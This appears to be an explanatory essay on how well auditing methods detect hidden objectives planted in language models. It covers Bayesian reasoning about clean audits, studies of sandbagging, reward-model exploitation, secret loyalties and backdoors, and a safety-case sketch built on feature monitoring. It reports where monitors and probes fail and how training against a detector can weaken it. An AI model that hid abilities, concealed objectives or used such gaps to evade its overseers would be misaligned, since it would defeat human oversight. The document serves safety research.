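Researchers can't observe that a mechanism is absent from a real network, but they can measure how often a method finds one they planted. They train a known behaviour into a test network, give the network to auditors who haven't been told what the behaviour is, and count how often the auditors find it. We can use this detection rate to calculate how much a clean audit should reassure us.

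Suppose 10% of models have a hidden mechanism, and a method finds it 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a mechanism, and 20 of these pass the audit. The other 900 pass too, so the chance that a model has a hidden mechanism after it passes is

20 / (20 + 900) ≈ 2.2%

That is lower than 10%, but it doesn't rule the mechanism out. Lowering the probability from 10% to 0.1% would take a detection rate of 99.1%. The final probability also depends on the starting one, which is a guess. An auditor who started at 50% would still put the probability at 17% after the same clean result.

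False alarms reduce the reliability of a flag more than that of a pass. If the method also flags 30% of the models without a hidden mechanism, the chance that a passing model has one rises only to 3.1%. But the method then flags 270 clean models along with the 80 real cases, so only 23% of its flags are correct.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models (programs that grade a model's answers during training) by exploiting the biases it believed they had. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

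Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included inspecting SAE features, testing the model's behaviour and searching the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

This result is encouraging, but the successful teams had two advantages over the fourth, so it doesn't show how much looking inside the network helped them. The game also covered only one model, and people who know the answer can't play it again.

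AI agents can play the same game repeatedly, because each run starts afresh. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent solved the game 13% of the time. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%, about the chance that at least one of four independent runs would succeed. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. These rates may somewhat overstate the agent's ability, since the researchers had also used this game to develop it.

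Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations with each test model and found seven of ten planted behaviours. It did so by producing many suspicious-looking transcripts, which a person then had to review. Anthropic also used this agent on Claude Opus 4 before release, and it found behaviours that nobody had planted. In a real audit like this, researchers can count the behaviours the agent found but not the ones it missed.

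### Detection rates on larger sets of models

Testing a method on one planted objective can't show how well it works on others. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or cheating on programming tests, and rarely admits to it when asked. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

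| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that collects varied text completions | 58.0% |
| A helper model that has the target write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| A helper model that starts the target's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Answers with the target's activations pushed towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

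The three best tools are black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools, which use its activations, helped on the less resistant models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, raising the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the less resistant models that had learned it from sample conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On the more resistant models, white-box tools made the agent slightly worse.

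SAEs gave little benefit overall, but they helped in some cases. For one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in only one of 16 runs by chatting, but in eight when guided by SAE features for AI governance and criticism of government. In another case, the SAE produced a feature for the input and output format of programming problems, a good clue that the model was cheating on tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed it.

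Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, and it may narrow as agents improve. For an auditor, this means a detection rate measures the whole procedure, including whoever reads the output, rather than the SAE alone.

The 58% can't go straight into the calculation at the start of this section. The agent ended every run with ten guesses, with no option to report that it had found nothing, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. All 56 models also contained something to find, so the benchmark has no clean models on which to count false alarms.

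Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) gave white-box tools a fairer chance in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest. Some models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some gave a false one. When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. If a benchmark doesn't control for this, a tool can appear to uncover something the model would have said anyway.

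When explanations were missing or false, tools based on gradients improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs, circuit tracing and the logit lens (which reads a middle-layer activation as if it came from the last layer, to see which tokens it favours) gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests this is because gradients tracked which facts affected the decision, whereas most of the other tools mainly reflected which facts were in the prompt and their values. For example, a car's colour can be clear from the activations even if the rule ignores it.

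*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested five black-box techniques on models trained to favour a particular person or group. Auditors were given four levels of information. At the first three, the techniques detected none of the planted loyalties and raised no false alarms on ordinary models. Detection rose modestly once the auditor knew whom the model was loyal to. When the techniques detect nothing, passing the audit doesn't change the probability of a hidden loyalty, so a model with a 10% chance of having one before the audit still has a 10% chance afterwards.

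### An audit with clean models in it

The UK AI Security Institute ran a game that also penalized false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and another tried to work out which of them were sandbagging, meaning that they hid abilities during tests. Two models were sandbagging and three were not, though two of those three had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives.

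After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They identified one of the two sandbaggers, but they also put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three honest models. They were confident that the other sandbagger was "the only model that should be deployed."

The auditors had relied mainly on black-box methods, but they also had linear probes, which are simple formulas used to check the activations for signs of deception. A probe correctly indicated sandbagging in one model across many tasks, and Taylor and colleagues judge that the auditors would have done somewhat better by trusting it. But the double negatives also triggered the probes, and the auditors had no good way to tell which readings were right.

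They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, which brought them to two correct out of five. In later analysis, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement wasn't proof of sandbagging. Such training may be more useful for restoring hidden abilities than for detecting sandbagging, because a developer who can restore an ability before testing doesn't need to know whether the model was hiding it.

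Taylor and colleagues warn that one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from a practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate. Including models with nothing to find is still the right design, because auditors who expect every model to contain something hidden will find something suspicious in all of them.

### Anthropic's safety case sketch

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), Anthropic imagined how a developer might make one for a model that could cause a catastrophe and might try to undermine its own tests. (ASL-4 is a risk level in the company's safety policy.) One of the sketches relies on interpretability. All the evidence in that sketch is hypothetical, and Anthropic says that none of the sketches fully succeeds.

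The imagined developers proceed roughly as follows:

1. They train feature dictionaries on every layer of the model and have a weaker, trusted model label the features.
2. They pick out features of concern. A feature for deception is of moderate concern, because it will often be active in harmless situations. A feature for the intent to carry out a harmful plan is of high concern, because it should almost never be.
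3. They monitor these features while people use the model. A feature of high concern ends the session, and if this happens more than a handful of times, they withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.
4. They also adjust features related to truth so that the model accepts a statement that it is being tested, or that nobody is watching, and check that it behaves the same way in both cases.

The developers validate the monitoring by repeating the process on three test models with planted misalignment. In the optimistic story, features of high concern activate whenever a test model misbehaves and only then, and switching them off prevents the misbehaviour. The developers then hold a contest in which one team plants mechanisms and another tries to find them. They never use the features in training, because training a model against a detector can weaken the detector.

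An auditor would get more from this plan than from a list of features, because test models can prove the plan's claim wrong. The developers claim only that harmful reasoning will set off at least one of the features, which is narrower than claiming that the features truly describe the network's computation.

### Features that never appear in the data

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill asked how the developers would find features of high concern. A dictionary generally learns only features that are active somewhere in its training data. The monitoring plan requires that features of high concern are almost never active in normal use, so a dictionary trained on normal use is unlikely to contain them.

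Goldowsky-Dill suggested several ways around this. Developers could train the dictionary on the model as it was before safety training, or on activations recorded while the model reads transcripts of harmful behaviour. They could also instruct the model to misbehave, or disturb its activations until it does, although a safe model ought to refuse catastrophic instructions. Features of moderate concern, such as lying, are easier to elicit, since a model can lie harmlessly while playing a dishonest car salesman. All of these methods work only if a feature learned in one situation also activates in another. Goldowsky-Dill thought developers might gather enough evidence to find this likely, but not enough to be highly confident.

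Anthropic's reply accepted that this was an open problem and that individual features might not be enough. A combination could work better, such as an alarm that sounds when a feature for harmful intent is active and features for a fictional character are not. The sketch mentions the difficulty that a model writing about Voldemort will represent harmful plans.

The sketch also partly addresses the problem of missing features. The developers measure how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor (misbehaviour set off by a specific context) and how many times a feature must occur before a dictionary learns it. If, hypothetically, planting takes 500 examples and learning takes 100, then at least a fifth of the model's training data should contain the backdoor's features often enough for a dictionary to learn them. Anthropic expects an accidental mechanism to need more examples than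 a deliberate one, which would make it easier to find. But it concedes that the real numbers might require an impractically large dictionary or amount of data.

### Three detections out of three

Suppose the validation goes perfectly and the method catches all three test models. If its true detection rate is d, the chance of three successes in a row is d³. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest rate that the result fails to rule out with 95% confidence:

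d³ = 0.05, so d ≈ 37%

A method that misses nearly two-thirds of hidden mechanisms would still get a perfect score one time in twenty. This is the 3/n rule for clean prompts applied to test models, in its exact form because n is so small. The table gives the detection rate that longer unbroken runs would support, and what a clean audit would then be worth to someone who began at 10%:

| Test models caught, with no misses | Detection rate supported | Chance of a hidden mechanism after a clean audit |
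|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 6.6% |
| 14 | 81% | 2.1% |
| 59 | 95% | 0.5% |
| 299 | 99% | 0.1% |

These figures are more pessimistic than a best guess. An auditor who began by thinking every detection rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would expect a rate of 80% after three successes, the figure in the first example. But a safety case needs the pessimistic figure because it has to convince people who don't share the auditor's starting assumptions.

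A method that misses some planted behaviours can still do as well as one with a perfect score on a few models, if it is tested on enough of them. Anthropic's conversational agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, which by the same standard supports a detection rate of at least 39%, slightly higher than the minimum supported by finding three out of three.

Catching each test model misbehaving a thousand times would add little evidence, because all thousand cases share one planted mechanism. They show that the method works reliably on that mechanism, but very little about whether it would find a different one. The 56 models in *AuditBench* likewise contain only 14 behaviours. Anthropic raises a related problem with repeated contests, where the auditors may lose a round, improve their method and then win every later round. The improved method may only fit the test models its designers have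 seen. A cautious auditor would count only results from test models made after the last change to the method.

Researchers choose which behaviours to plant and how, so planted mechanisms are not a random sample of the mechanisms an auditor might meet. The estimates above assume that they are. If a method finds 80% of planted mechanisms but only 40% of natural ones, the chance of a hidden mechanism after a clean audit is 6.3%, not 2.2%. A larger benchmark of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

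### Do planted mechanisms resemble natural ones?

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this leaves obvious traces in the model's activations. They ran 33 of these models and the originals on the same 10,000 ordinary passages, unrelated to the planted behaviours, and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. Yet for a model trained on false facts about baking, the average difference corresponded to words such as "culinary".

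An AI agent with this information identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as an agent that could only chat with the models, and identified specific details over 30 times as well. A natural mechanism might not leave such marks, because ordinary training covers many subjects at once. When Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data, the marks mostly disappeared.

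Mixing in unrelated data was a less dependable remedy in *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). They planted three harmless quirks, including a habit of mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. For each quirk, they trained a family of models in several ways and tried to make the models show the quirk about equally often. They then looked for the quirks with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Across eight comparisons, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk much harder to find in two, much easier in two, and made little difference in four.

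The oracles' success depended heavily on how the quirk was planted. On average, they led an investigator to the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers. Quirks planted as part of the developers' own training process, probably the most realistic method, also tended to be among the hardest to find. Szablewski and colleagues used models with only about a billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones. Still, an auditor who tested a detection method on only one type of planted model could misjudge its detection rate by a factor of two or more.

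They also generally got their best results by comparing a model with its original version. For a natural mechanism, there may be no version of the model that differs only in lacking that mechanism.

Planting a mechanism can damage a model in ways that make the mechanism harder to find, so a detection rate measured on planted mechanisms is not necessarily an upper limit on the rate for natural ones. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a gentler method. The logit lens improved most at revealing the hidden rule in the models that recovered the most general ability. Across 19 models with the planted quirks, the logit lens's success also correlated with general knowledge, with a coefficient of 0.76.

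Results were mixed for medical models with planted biases. Models with a racial bias revealed more of it the better they were at medicine, while those with a gender bias revealed less of it the better they were at ordinary conversation. These correlations don't give auditors a way to correct a published detection rate, but auditors can check that a test model still matches the original in conversation and reasoning before counting it for or against a method.

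Deception raises a deeper problem, because it is unclear whether planted deception is the same kind that a scheming model would use. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish reflexive from strategic deception. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to, whereas someone bluffing at poker acts on a belief about what the other player will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum, so a detector that catches it might be responding to something that a scheming model lacks.

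Training on invented documents can give a model false beliefs, which it might then lie about, but researchers still have to establish that the model holds those beliefs. They can confidently label deception when a model writes its plan in its reasoning. But a detector tested only on such cases may only be recognising the written plan, and auditors most need a detector for cases where the model doesn't write its plan down. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers don't have the examples they need to test a detector of strategic deception.

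They don't claim that existing detectors will fail on real scheming. Detectors trained on simple cases may generalise well, as many other machine learning methods have. But nobody can currently check, and a developer would need good evidence before delaying a valuable model because a detector flagged it. The first model caught scheming on its own initiative would be a far better test case than any model with planted scheming. Waiting for one is risky, though, and it would provide only a single test case.
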